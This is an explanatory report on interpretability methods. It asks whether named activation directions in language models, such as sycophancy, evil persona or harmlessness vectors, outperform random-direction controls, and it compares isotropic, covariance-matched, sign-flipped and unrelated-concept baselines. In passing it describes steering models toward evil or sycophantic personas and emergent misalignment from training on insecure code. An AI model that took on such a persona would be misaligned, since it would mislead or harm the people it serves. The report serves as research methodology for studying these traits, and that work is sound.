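# Do chosen honesty, harmlessness and persona directions in language models beat random ones?

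## What a chosen direction is, and why it is compared with random ones

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes on them layer by layer. Researchers have found that some traits of a model's output, such as flattery or malice, correlate with a shift of the activations in a particular direction. They name the direction ("honesty", "harmlessness", "sycophancy", "the evil persona") and use it to monitor the model or change what it writes. The name implies that this particular direction has something to do with the trait. To check this, researchers often put random directions through the same experiment and see whether they do as well.

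### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. After any layer, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

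*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports that an activation has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. Both are open models that appear often in this research. One activation of Qwen is therefore a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. No single coordinate is special, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect sycophancy to sit in one coordinate, and researchers look for it along directions that mix many of them.

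Researchers sometimes use a subspace when one direction seems too few. A subspace of rank k is the set of all linear combinations of k independent directions, so it is a line for k = 1 and a plane for k = 2. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses persona subspaces of rank 4 in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions.

### From two system prompts to a vector

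Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is a good example of how researchers find the direction for a trait. Anthropic looked in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for directions for three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts).

*Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a process that starts from a trait's name and a short description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also wrote 40 neutral questions, including one about how to treat animals. The target model answered each question ten times under each prompt. Under the evil prompt, it might write that animals should suffer and die, and under the helpful prompt, that people should treat them with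 kindness.

Not every answer obeys its prompt, so a filter follows. In the version of the recipe that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied to the open model OLMo-3, a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the intended persona and once for coherence, and only answers above 50 on both scores stay in. For each surviving answer the researchers average the residual stream at one layer over all the answer's tokens. That leaves one vector h per answer. The persona vector is the difference in means:

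v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the answers with the trait and h⁻ for the answers without it. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever both groups share, such as the language, the topic of the question and the fact that both are answers.

### Adding, projecting out and reading

Once v exists, researchers can do three things with it. Let h be an activation and u the direction v scaled to length one.

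Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αu

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Projecting out removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For a subspace of rank k, with k perpendicular unit directions as the columns of a matrix U, the same operation is h′ = h − UUᵀh. Reading leaves the activation alone and only measures how far it extends along the direction:

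s = h·u

In a two-dimensional example with h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the reading s is 2. Projecting u out of h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Steering h with α = 5 gives (5, 5).

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, both read and steered with one vector, for altruism, in Qwen 2.5-7B. Prompts that encouraged generosity raised the reading. In a game where the model could give away any part of $100, steering raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55, at a coefficient of 3.

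### Features from sparse autoencoders

Finding a direction by subtraction requires someone to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the directions first, and people then try to work out what each one represents. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with the amount of it present in a given activation. Some features seem relevant to the question of this report. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Willison quotes a list of features that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "sycophantic praise".

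Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the residual stream, just as they would add a persona vector. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Are My Names*, using Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and an SAE with about 65,000 directions. They looked for features of the model's default Assistant character or of the roles it plays. At the middle of the three layers they examined, 31,357 features were active at the token positions of interest. Their filters cut these to 225, of which they judged five to bring out Assistant traits. When features are selected from tens of thousands of candidates, some will look meaningful by chance, so the filters matter, and a feature needs a comparison with random directions as much as a difference in means does.

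### Why a change in behaviour does not identify its cause

When Anthropic steered a model with its evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. With the sycophancy vector, it flattered the user. Anthropic took this as a sign of "a cause-and-effect relation" between the vectors and the character the model expresses. Adding the vectors did change the behaviour, but it is still unclear whether it changed because the vectors carry the concepts of evil and sycophancy. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists other possible explanations: the direction may disrupt the model broadly, it may be an artefact of how researchers built it, or it may carry a tendency to oppose the user. The last one matters for the paper's own test case, a direction against sycophancy, because a model that contradicts every user would also appear less sycophantic.

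The added vectors are large enough that they could disrupt the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured strength relative to the typical length of an activation, and for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness in OLMo-3 they added a vector half that length. No simple formula predicts the effect of such an addition. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that each layer adds to the stream, but what it adds is a non-linear function of what it receives, so a vector added at layer 10 changes what every later layer contributes. At extreme strengths, Sun and Zhang saw less varied answers, stated reasons that did not match the final choice, and switches between English and Chinese. When Anthropic subtracted a persona vector to reduce a bad trait, the trait weakened but the model also became less capable.

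Damage of this kind can look like a change of character. Suppose a model faces questions with two possible answers and picks the flattering one 80% of the time. If a push scrambles the model until it answers at random, that rate falls to 50%, and measured sycophancy drops by 30 points.

A second worry concerns the examples. *SYNC* (2026), on steering models towards several personas, gives the standard justification for the difference in means: two responses to the same prompt differ only in how they express the persona, so averaging the differences cancels the common part and leaves the persona direction. The cancelling is sound. The "only" is an assumption, and often a doubtful one. If the evil answers also tend to be shorter, or more theatrical, then

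v = (trait difference) + (difference in length, style and topic)

and the second term survives the averaging just as well as the first. More examples do not help, since the difference is systematic.

The form of the examples also affects the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three evil vectors for OLMo-3, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three steered the model towards evil, but the cosine between any two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was below 0.5, so the vectors differed considerably.

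Nadaf went further than most to keep such differences out. The model wrote each response once, under a neutral prompt, and then processed the same tokens twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Even though the wording of the response was identical, the resulting persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with a style subspace, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces of that rank overlap by about 0.0016. Most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, but the two overlap far more than random subspaces do.

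Researchers usually try adding a direction at many layers and strengths. For each behaviour, Raj first tested every layer at strengths +1 and −1, then tried eight non-zero strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one, for 72 settings in the second round alone. If a direction had no effect and the 72 measurements varied independently by chance, the best would still average about 2.4 standard deviations above zero. To guard against this, Raj froze the winning setting and measured it again on fresh questions. The gains held up, and their rankings on the old and new questions correlated at 0.945.

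Testing on fresh questions removes the luck but not the advantage of having searched. If researchers test a random direction only at the layer and strength that suited the chosen one, the comparison favors the chosen direction, because they never searched for the settings that suit the random one.

### "It works" and "it is specific"

Efficacy is the claim that steering along v changes the model's behaviour compared with no steering. Specificity is the claim that the effect comes from this direction rather than from any push of similar strength. People who want a tool may care mainly about efficacy, but anyone who calls v "the sycophancy direction" is claiming specificity.

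The two claims require an experiment to rule out different null hypotheses. Let T(v) be the measured effect of the chosen direction v, such as the rise in a sycophancy score. For efficacy, the null hypothesis is that T(v) is zero. For specificity, it is that T(v) is not unusual among the effects T(r) of random directions r put through the same procedure. These effects T(r) form the null distribution. Suppose the chosen direction raises sycophancy by 20 points. If random directions change the score by anything from −5 to +5 points, a rise of 20 is unusual. If they change it by anything from −25 to +25, a rise of 20 is within the range expected from a push of that size, so it doesn't support specificity.

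Random directions often have some effect, so the null hypothesis should not be that they do nothing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues expected their random controls to leave trait scores nearly unchanged, but for sycophancy the controls mostly lowered the score. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) gives figures for another case, using a direction for events in stories rather than for a value or persona.

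The outcome was the rate of one category, labelled SOCIAL, in text from an OLMo model, and the control was a single random direction perpendicular to the chosen one. At a strength of 16, the random direction alone lowered the rate by 6.58 points. Compared with the random direction, the chosen direction raised the rate by 23.70 points when steering upwards and lowered it by 17.78 when steering downwards. Compared with no steering, the changes were about 17 points up and 24 down. A comparison with no steering would therefore have understated the upward effect and overstated the downward one, since the random direction alone accounted for more than a quarter of the fall. As the paper acknowledges, one random direction cannot show how far others would have moved the rate.

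For a subspace, the null hypothesis is likewise that projecting out, adding or reading the chosen subspace of rank k has no more effect than doing the same with random subspaces of rank k. The ranks must match because projecting out more dimensions removes more of the activation, and projecting out all of them leaves nothing. The comparison can still be uneven at equal rank, because a chosen subspace may contain far more of an activation's squared length than a random one. A random subspace of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions contains on average 4/5,120 of it, or less than 0.1%.

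If an experiment fails to reject the null hypothesis, the direction may still be meaningful, because the test may be too weak to detect a real effect. Rejecting the null hypothesis rules out the possibility that any push would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that the direction encodes the trait it is named after. For example, a vector that mostly encodes theatrical style could beat every random direction in the space on a test of evil if the judge mistakes theatrical answers for evil ones. Detecting this problem requires random directions that inherit some of the format and topic of the example pairs.

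## Which random directions to compare with

A random direction may share only its length with the chosen one, or it may also come from the same layer, example pairs and method. The less it shares, the easier it usually is to beat. Two papers can therefore both report that an honesty direction beat random directions, even if one result rules out only the possibility that any change of that size would have the same effect, while the other rules out further explanations.

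### Isotropic directions

Researchers create an isotropic random direction by drawing an independent number from a standard normal distribution for each dimension, then scaling the resulting vector to the length of the chosen direction. Before scaling, the vector's probability density depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely. The random direction therefore matches the chosen one only in length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used this control for a direction meant to govern when a model declines to answer. Stronger pushes along random directions produced no clear trend in how often the model abstained, though the control consisted of a single generation run.

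Nearly all isotropic directions are almost perpendicular to the chosen one. To see why, turn the coordinates so that the chosen direction u is the first axis. The cosine between u and a random unit vector r is then just the first coordinate of r. The squares of r's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. So the cosine has a mean of zero and

sd(cos) = 1/√d

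The cosine between an isotropic random direction and a fixed one should have a standard deviation of 0.017 in Qwen2.5 7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120. Luo and colleagues drew 320 such random directions in Qwen3-14B and measured the cosine of each with their anti-sycophancy direction. The standard deviation was 0.0141, as expected, and 90% of the cosines were between −0.022 and 0.024.

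Drawing more random directions does not help find one that resembles the chosen direction. In 5,120 dimensions, the chance that an isotropic direction has a cosine above 0.3 with a given direction is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. The control therefore compares the chosen direction only with directions that are almost unrelated to it. Some researchers make the random direction exactly perpendicular to the chosen one, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* did, but this changes very little, because on average only 1/5,120 of a random direction's squared length lies along the chosen direction.

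If the chosen direction beats isotropic random ones, the length of the push alone does not explain its effect. Isotropic controls are very easy to beat on any measure of overlap, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In about 5,000 dimensions, two directions with a cosine of 0.1 share only 1% of their squared length, but that cosine is seven standard deviations from the chance average of zero.

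### Random subspaces of matched rank

To get a random subspace of rank k, researchers draw k isotropic directions and make them perpendicular to one another. By the argument above, each direction captures on average 1/d of any fixed vector's squared length, so the subspace captures k/d. For k = 4 and d = 5,120, that average is 0.00078, and only about one draw in twenty captures more than 0.0019.

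The average overlap between two random subspaces of rank k is also k/d, where overlap is the average squared cosine of their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only lines perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, which gives k angles in total.

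Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the angle between two probe subspaces with the angle between random subspaces of the same rank. One probe was trained to read the correct answer to a question and the other to read the answer the model would give. The mean principal angle between the probe subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in the late ones, compared with about 88.7° for the random subspaces.

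The subspaces are much closer than chance, even though 80° is nearly perpendicular. The cosine of 80° is 0.17, against 0.023 for 88.7°. The chance level depends on the measure. Park and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment, which compares the activations after projecting them onto each subspace. On that measure, random subspaces scored up to about 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

Ratios to chance can mislead when the chance level is very low. Nadaf reports that persona subspaces from four unrelated domains overlap by 0.513, which is 657 times the random level of 0.00078. With a random level that low, even an overlap of 0.01 would be 13 times chance, so the absolute overlap is more informative.

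Projecting out two subspaces of equal rank can also remove different amounts of activation. Nadaf acknowledges this about the random subspace in the persona experiments, which was a single draw. To carry a realistic share of the residual stream, a control has to match the distribution of the activations.

### Directions that follow the activations

Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Isotropic random directions are drawn without regard to this, since every direction is equally likely. Suppose that 10 of 5,120 dimensions hold half of the variance, spread evenly among them, and that the rest hold the other half. An isotropic direction carries on average 1/5,120 of the variance. A direction drawn in proportion to the variance has about half of its squared length in those 10 dimensions and carries about 2.5% of the variance, or 128 times as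 much. Projecting out an isotropic direction therefore removes almost none of the variation in the activations, far less than projecting out a direction drawn in proportion to the variance.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured how much the choice of random directions matters. They pushed GPT-2 small's residual stream along various directions at layer 6 and recorded the KL divergence between the next-token predictions before and after, averaged over about 2 million tokens. Their covariance-matched control was the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real ones. Another control was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. These two controls had almost the same effect on the output, and both had a larger effect than isotropic directions.

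An earlier version of the control used the direction from the current activation towards a random one. Moving along that direction subtracts some of the current activation, which partly erases what the model was computing. Lee and Heimersheim found that this made the output change more, so they left the current activation out of the direction.

The choice of random directions changed how one well-known result was interpreted. Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, so the autoencoder's errors seemed pathological. The errors looked fairly ordinary when compared with covariance-matched random directions, although the comparison varied from layer to layer.

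A related control uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the activations vary along them. Researchers keep the top k, draw a weight for each from a normal distribution, add up the weighted components, and scale the result to length one. The random direction then lies entirely in the subspace where activations vary most. Luo and colleagues drew 320 such directions from the top eight components in Qwen3-14B. Their cosines with the anti-sycophancy direction had a standard deviation of 0.338, 24 times the figure for isotropic directions, and 7.8% of the cosines were above 0.5.

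From this spread one can work out how much of the chosen direction lies inside the eight components. Call that share of its squared length f. The part of u inside the subspace then has length √f, and a random unit vector in k dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√k along any fixed direction within them. It follows that

sd(cos) = √(f/k), and so f = k · sd(cos)² = 8 × 0.338² ≈ 0.91

About nine-tenths of the anti-sycophancy direction lies in eight of 5,120 dimensions, compared with 0.16% for an arbitrary direction. How surprising this is depends on which activations the eight dimensions were derived from, because two groups of examples that differ consistently along a direction create variance along it. Either way, the random directions are drawn from much the same space as the chosen direction, so it has to beat other directions along which the activations vary strongly.

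Activations can vary a lot along a direction without the model being especially sensitive to it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the top 15 principal components with the 15 directions of highest curvature, along which the output reacts most sharply to a push. The mean cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what two random subspaces give. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result, because pushes that follow the covariance can have more effect on average than isotropic ones even if the few most sensitive directions lie elsewhere. The low overlap does mean that a principal-component control can match the chosen direction's variance and still disturb the model more or less than that direction does.

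### Sign-flipped directions

None of the controls so far uses the example pairs from which researchers built the chosen direction. Sign-flipped directions do. For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation on the example with the trait minus the activation on the example without it. The chosen direction is the average of these n differences. A sign-flipped direction gives each difference a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, before averaging:

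w = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

After the flips, the positive member of each pair is no longer chosen consistently. Everything else stays the same, including the texts, the layer, the averaging and, after rescaling, the length. Luo and colleagues showed that the trait often does not cancel out as expected, so the resulting direction can still be related to the original.

Let u be the chosen direction scaled to length one. The component of w along u is the average of the terms εᵢ(dᵢ·u). The signs are independent, so this component has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

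rms(dᵢ·u)/√n

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The squared length of w is the sum of all products εᵢεⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), divided by n². For i ≠ j these average to zero, which leaves the sum of the squared lengths, so w has a typical length of

rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n

The cosine between w and u is the component divided by the length. The √n cancels, and

sd(cos) ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The flips shrink the trait component of the average, but they shrink everything else in it by a similar factor. When researchers scale w back up to the length of the chosen direction, the trait component grows along with the rest.

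Suppose each pair difference extends 3 units along u and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair. Each has length 5, so A = 3/5 = 0.6. With 100 pairs, a typical draw has about 10 more of one sign than of the other. Its component along u is then 3 × 10/100 = 0.3, the perpendicular parts average to a vector of length about 0.4, and the cosine is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Collecting more pairs shrinks both parts by the same factor, so the cosine stays at about 0.6. With 10,000 pairs, for example, the two parts are 0.03 and 0.04.

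A measures how much of an individual pair difference lies along the average difference. If all the pair differences were identical, A would be 1 and every sign-flipped direction would be either the chosen direction or its opposite. So the cleaner the contrast, the more the sign-flipped directions resemble the direction they are meant to test.

For the anti-sycophancy direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, A was 0.606. Over 320 sign-flipped draws, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, about 40 times the isotropic spread. The cosine was above 0.5 in 25.3% of the draws and above 0.9 in nearly 5%.

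Luo and colleagues then calculated A at seven layers for each set of pairs they had stored, which covered anti-sycophancy and compliance with harmless requests in Qwen3-14B, and anti-sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of the 21 combinations of set and layer, they simulated 4,000 sign-flipped directions. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921, and the proportion of directions with a cosine above 0.5 ranged from 15% to 48%. A predicted the standard deviations with a correlation of 0.979 and a mean absolute error of 0.075.

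The formula is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate when some pair differences are much longer than others. All 21 cells come from two related series of Qwen models, so other models may behave differently, but the derivation doesn't rely on anything specific to Qwen. Anyone with stored activations can calculate A without rerunning the model.

### Whether the test is valid and what it can distinguish

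Luo and colleagues argue that the test is valid even though the random draws closely resemble the chosen direction. Its validity depends on exchangeability, which means that if the trait made no consistent difference, swapping the two members of a pair would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The chosen direction would then be one more draw from the null distribution, and it would land in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. This argument doesn't require the draws to be perpendicular to the chosen direction.

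The resemblance limits what the test can detect. When A = 1, about half of the sign-flipped directions are identical to the chosen one and tie with it, so the p-value is always about one half and the test, though valid, can never detect an effect. The problem is milder when A is around 0.6, but if a chosen direction fails to beat its sign-flipped versions, the effect may be unspecific, or the versions that matched it may have been near copies. In the Qwen3-14B test, four of the 320 draws outdid the chosen direction, and all four had cosines with it above 0.80. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing A and the distribution of the cosines with the p-value.

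Exchangeability can also fail, which makes a win misleading. In the anti-sycophancy pairs, the positive answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so swapping them would change the data even if the activations held nothing about sycophancy. A direction that separates "No" from "Yes" could beat all of its sign-flipped versions, because the flips scramble the two words along with the trait. Every pair had this pattern, so the data could not show how much the words contributed. Sign-flipping preserves the topic and format that the two members of a pair share, but it cannot reveal a confound that consistently separates them.

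Balancing the signs reduces the resemblance. For a later experiment, Luo and colleagues drew signs with exactly eight positive and eight negative in each block of 16 pairs, so whatever all pairs share cancels exactly. In the example above, where every pair extends 3 units along u, a balanced draw has no component along u, and only differences between pairs can remain. However, the original labelling is not balanced, because all its signs are positive. Even under the null hypothesis, it is therefore not one of the possible draws, so the simple argument for validity no longer applies.

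Sign-flipped directions have been harder to beat than isotropic ones. Raj tested chosen directions in 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, comparing each with 20 isotropic and 20 sign-flipped directions of the same length. The chosen direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for isotropic directions in 105 combinations and the 97.5th percentile for sign-flipped directions in 79. In Llama 3.1, it did so in 90.6% of combinations against isotropic directions and 53.1% against sign-flipped ones, while in Llama 2 the rate was 95.7% against both. Neither kind of random direction moved the behaviour much on average, so the sign-flipped ones were harder to beat because their effects varied more. This would be expected if many of them pointed partly along or partly against the chosen direction.

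In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) reports an experiment in which the two sorts of control led to opposite conclusions. It concerned hints rather than traits. A model read a question and a hint that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, and it later explained its answer. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that encode which option the hint named, then projected them out of the activations to see whether the explanation depended on them. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the fitted directions had a larger effect than removing random directions with the same covariance as the activations, for all three random seeds. But removing directions fitted in the same way to scrambled option labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect.

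The effect was only 0.28% as large as that of changing the hint itself. Scrambling labels among several options also differs slightly from flipping signs, because it changes which options are paired with each other. The scrambled directions may have had an effect because they still pointed partly along the real ones. Measuring the cosines between the scrambled and real directions would help distinguish this leftover signal from a flaw in the fitting procedure.

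Eftekharizadeh also checked how much of the activation each direction removed when projected out. The scrambled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the real ones, but the covariance-matched directions removed about 1.9 times as much. The amounts can differ even though every direction had length one, because projecting out a direction removes however much of the activation lies along it.

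### Random SAE features

Randomly drawn features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are a control with the structure of learned features but no connection to the trait. They are the natural comparison when the chosen direction is itself an SAE feature, because the claim is then that this feature does something other features do not.

Lee and Heimersheim randomly drew autoencoder features that were active somewhere in the data but not in the text they were testing. These features changed GPT-2's output more than isotropic directions did, for every autoencoder they tried. A larger effect than isotropic directions therefore doesn't show that a chosen feature differs from an arbitrary one. The results were mixed when they compared the random features with covariance-matched directions. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features per activation had larger effects, so the random features should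 come from the same autoencoder as the chosen one.

Isotropic directions also have less coherent effects than real features. Danilov and colleagues drew 50 isotropic directions at each of three layers of Gemma and gave each one the peak strength of a randomly picked real feature. In order of layer, 36, 30 and 20 passed the study's gate. Of those, 69%, 77% and 85% were "indistinct", meaning they had a consistent effect in fewer than four groups of steering tests. Among real features, the figures were 26%, 26% and 21%. Unlike most isotropic directions, then, most real features have a recognizable effect, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the Assistant.

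None of the isotropic directions brought out Assistant traits, and Danilov and colleagues conclude that a large enough push does not produce these traits by itself. The sample is too small to support much more than that. If random directions brought out Assistant traits as often as the filtered features did at the middle layer (5 in 225), a sample of 30 would still contain none about half the time. Several hundred random features, put through the same filters, would be a much stronger control.

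### Directions for unrelated concepts

Researchers can also apply the same method to example pairs that contrast something unrelated, such as formal and casual wording, or medicine and sport. This changes only the concept, so the resulting direction still reflects a real difference between texts. It also keeps the other effects of building a direction by contrast, including the consistency between pairs that sign-flipping destroys.

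Nadaf has the clearest demonstration of why this matters, though it concerns changes to the model's weights rather than directions in its activations. The experiment tested whether the first training step on some data would shift a model's preference towards harmful answers. It measured this as the cosine between that step and the change in weights that raises the preference fastest. For insecure program code, which can make a model broadly misaligned when it is trained on it, the cosine was 0.0192, more than 6,000 times the 0.0000029 for a random direction. But the cosine for ordinary friendly chat was higher still, at 0.0233. Every direction built from real text scored far above the random one, so a score above random was not evidence that the data was harmful.

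Nadaf used the same kind of control for the persona subspaces, building style and topic subspaces from equally varied descriptions. Style subspaces from different domains overlapped at 0.801, compared with 0.513 for persona. These overlaps are about 1,000 times chance for style and 657 times for persona, so the persona figure is not a sign of anything special to personas. The style overlap may be high only because formal and casual wording differ in much the same way in every domain. Comparisons between concepts are more informative. The persona subspace overlaps the topic subspace at only 0.097 and the style subspace at 0.182, both well below the 0.513 between persona subspaces from different domains. Even 0.097 is about 60 times the random level for subspaces of that rank, which shows how easily subspaces built from text exceed the overlap expected of isotropic ones.

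It is hard to find concepts that are truly unrelated. Raj steered with the direction for each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, and measured the effect on the other six. At the depth where these side effects were largest, they changed the probability of the measured answer by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at other depths. The side effects were partly systematic, since directions with a higher cosine similarity to each other tended to push behaviour the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Refusal and corrigibility may well share something. If so, a refusal direction is a poor control for corrigibility, but it is informative for testing whether the two are the same direction.

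This suggests choosing the concepts from the rival explanations. If an anti-sycophancy direction might really be a direction for contradicting people, or for starting with "No", researchers can build those directions too and see whether they do as well. Such a control can expose a confound that remains after sign-flipping. Its weakness is the small number of concepts. With six other behaviours to compare, the anti-sycophancy direction would rank first one time in seven by chance, even if all seven directions were equally good.

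### The controls side by side

| Control | What it preserves | What a win means |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic direction | Length | An arbitrary push of this length does not have the same effect. |
| Random subspace of rank k | Number of dimensions | The effect does not come from the number of dimensions alone. |
| Covariance-matched direction, or the difference of two real activations | Typical variation of the activations | An ordinary difference between activations does not have the same effect. |
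| Direction inside the top principal components | Membership of the high-variance part of the space | The chosen direction does better than others along which activations vary strongly. |
| Sign-flipped direction | Example pairs, layer, recipe and often much of the chosen direction itself | Some consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs matters, whether the trait or a confound. With a large A, a loss says little. |
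| Random SAE feature | Structure of a learned feature | The chosen feature does more than an arbitrary feature from the same autoencoder. |
| Unrelated-concept direction | The recipe and a real, consistent contrast | The effect does not come with every contrast built this way, and the rival concepts tested do not explain it. |

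## Equal strength, enough draws and a valid p-value

After picking a kind of random direction, researchers must decide how hard to push along it and how many directions to draw. Either choice can change the result, because a random direction is easy to beat if the push is too weak, and a chosen direction that is no better than random has an even chance of beating a single random one.

### Three ways to match strength

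The simplest method is to give every direction the same length. Difference-in-means vectors vary in length, partly because the differences between paired examples align more closely for some traits than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that pair differences pointing in different directions cancel when averaged, which leaves a vector much shorter than a typical pair difference. Sign-flipping usually increases this cancellation. Without rescaling, the same coefficient would push the model harder along some directions than others.

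Equal length doesn't carry over between layers, because the activations themselves differ in length. Raj therefore also expresses each push as a fraction of the typical activation:

η = |α| · m / r

Here α is the coefficient, m the common length of the directions at that layer, and r the average length of an unsteered activation. With m = 10, r = 100 and α = 2, η is 0.2, so the push is a fifth as long as the average activation. η is useful for comparing layers and models. Across 56 steering settings, the loss in the models' ability to predict ordinary text rose with η, with a rank correlation of 0.819. But directions of equal length at the same layer already have the same η at a given α, so matching η doesn't make a comparison within one layer any fairer.

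Neither measure takes into account how strongly the model reacts. *FishBack* (2026) instead measures a push by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after it. Luo and colleagues matched directions in this way. For a direction v with coefficient c, they calculated

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(p₀ ‖ p_c)

where p₀ is the distribution over next tokens without steering and p_c the distribution with it. They adjusted c separately for each direction until κ, measured over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. The prompts had nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Matching on the sycophancy questions themselves would have equalized part of the effect that the experiment was meant to compare.

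### Why equal length can mean unequal disturbance

For a single prompt, let p_i(c) be the probability of token i when the push has coefficient c. The divergence is

K(c) = Σ p_i(0) · [log p_i(0) − log p_i(c)]

It is zero at c = 0 and never negative, so c = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero. For small pushes, the first term that matters is therefore the quadratic one, ½c²K″(0). The second derivative K″(0) is the Fisher information along v, written vᵀFv, where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a push in each direction. Averaging F over the neutral prompts gives

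κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show what this means for a push just before the model's final step. In that step the model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the push changes the logits at a rate δ_i, then

log p_i(c) = z_i + cδ_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j + cδ_j)

where z_i is the original logit. Only the last term is curved in c, and the second derivative of that logarithm at c = 0 is the variance of the δ_i, with each token weighted by its probability. So the divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes in the logits.

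Suppose there are only two possible tokens, each with a probability of 50%. A push that raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a divergence of about 0.02. A push of the same length could raise both logits by 0.2 and have a divergence of zero, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. In a context where one token has a probability of 99%, the first push has a divergence of only about 0.0008, 25 times less than at 50%.

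The quadratic formula also applies to pushes at earlier layers, but F then includes everything that later layers do to the push. Solving for the coefficient gives c ≈ √(2κ / vᵀFv), so a direction with 100 times the Fisher information needs only a tenth of the coefficient. If s is a behaviour score with gradient ∇s, the effect of the push is

Δs ≈ c vᵀ∇s ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

A test of specificity should compare how much directions change the behaviour for a given amount of general disturbance. When κ is fixed, directions differ only in this respect.

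The derivation holds only for small pushes. Entesari and colleagues note that for larger ones, the true divergence can be above or below the quadratic estimate. Luo and colleagues measured κ directly when they set the coefficients, so their matching doesn't rely on the approximation. However, the matching depends on the choice of prompts and the 16-token window, since two directions that disturb neutral text equally may disturb other text very differently. Also, a direction that has little effect on the model needs a very long push to reach the target, which may take the activations far outside their normal range.

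Raj matched random directions to the chosen direction on length and, separately, on divergence. To match divergence, Raj gave each random direction its own coefficient, which brought its divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours to within 10% of the chosen direction's. This worked in 94.7% of attempts. The chosen direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 105 of 109 combinations when they were matched on length, and in 92 when they were matched on divergence. Random directions of equal length had probably often disturbed the model less than the chosen ones did, which made them easier to exceed, although percentiles based on 20 draws are noisy.

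KL divergence can also set the steering strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) scales its steering vector according to a limit on the divergence. For a specificity test, it makes sense to report results under both equal vector length and equal divergence, because a direction that wins only under equal length may win because it disturbs the model more.

### The p-value and the number of draws

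Suppose that researchers draw B random directions and that b of them do at least as well as the chosen one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

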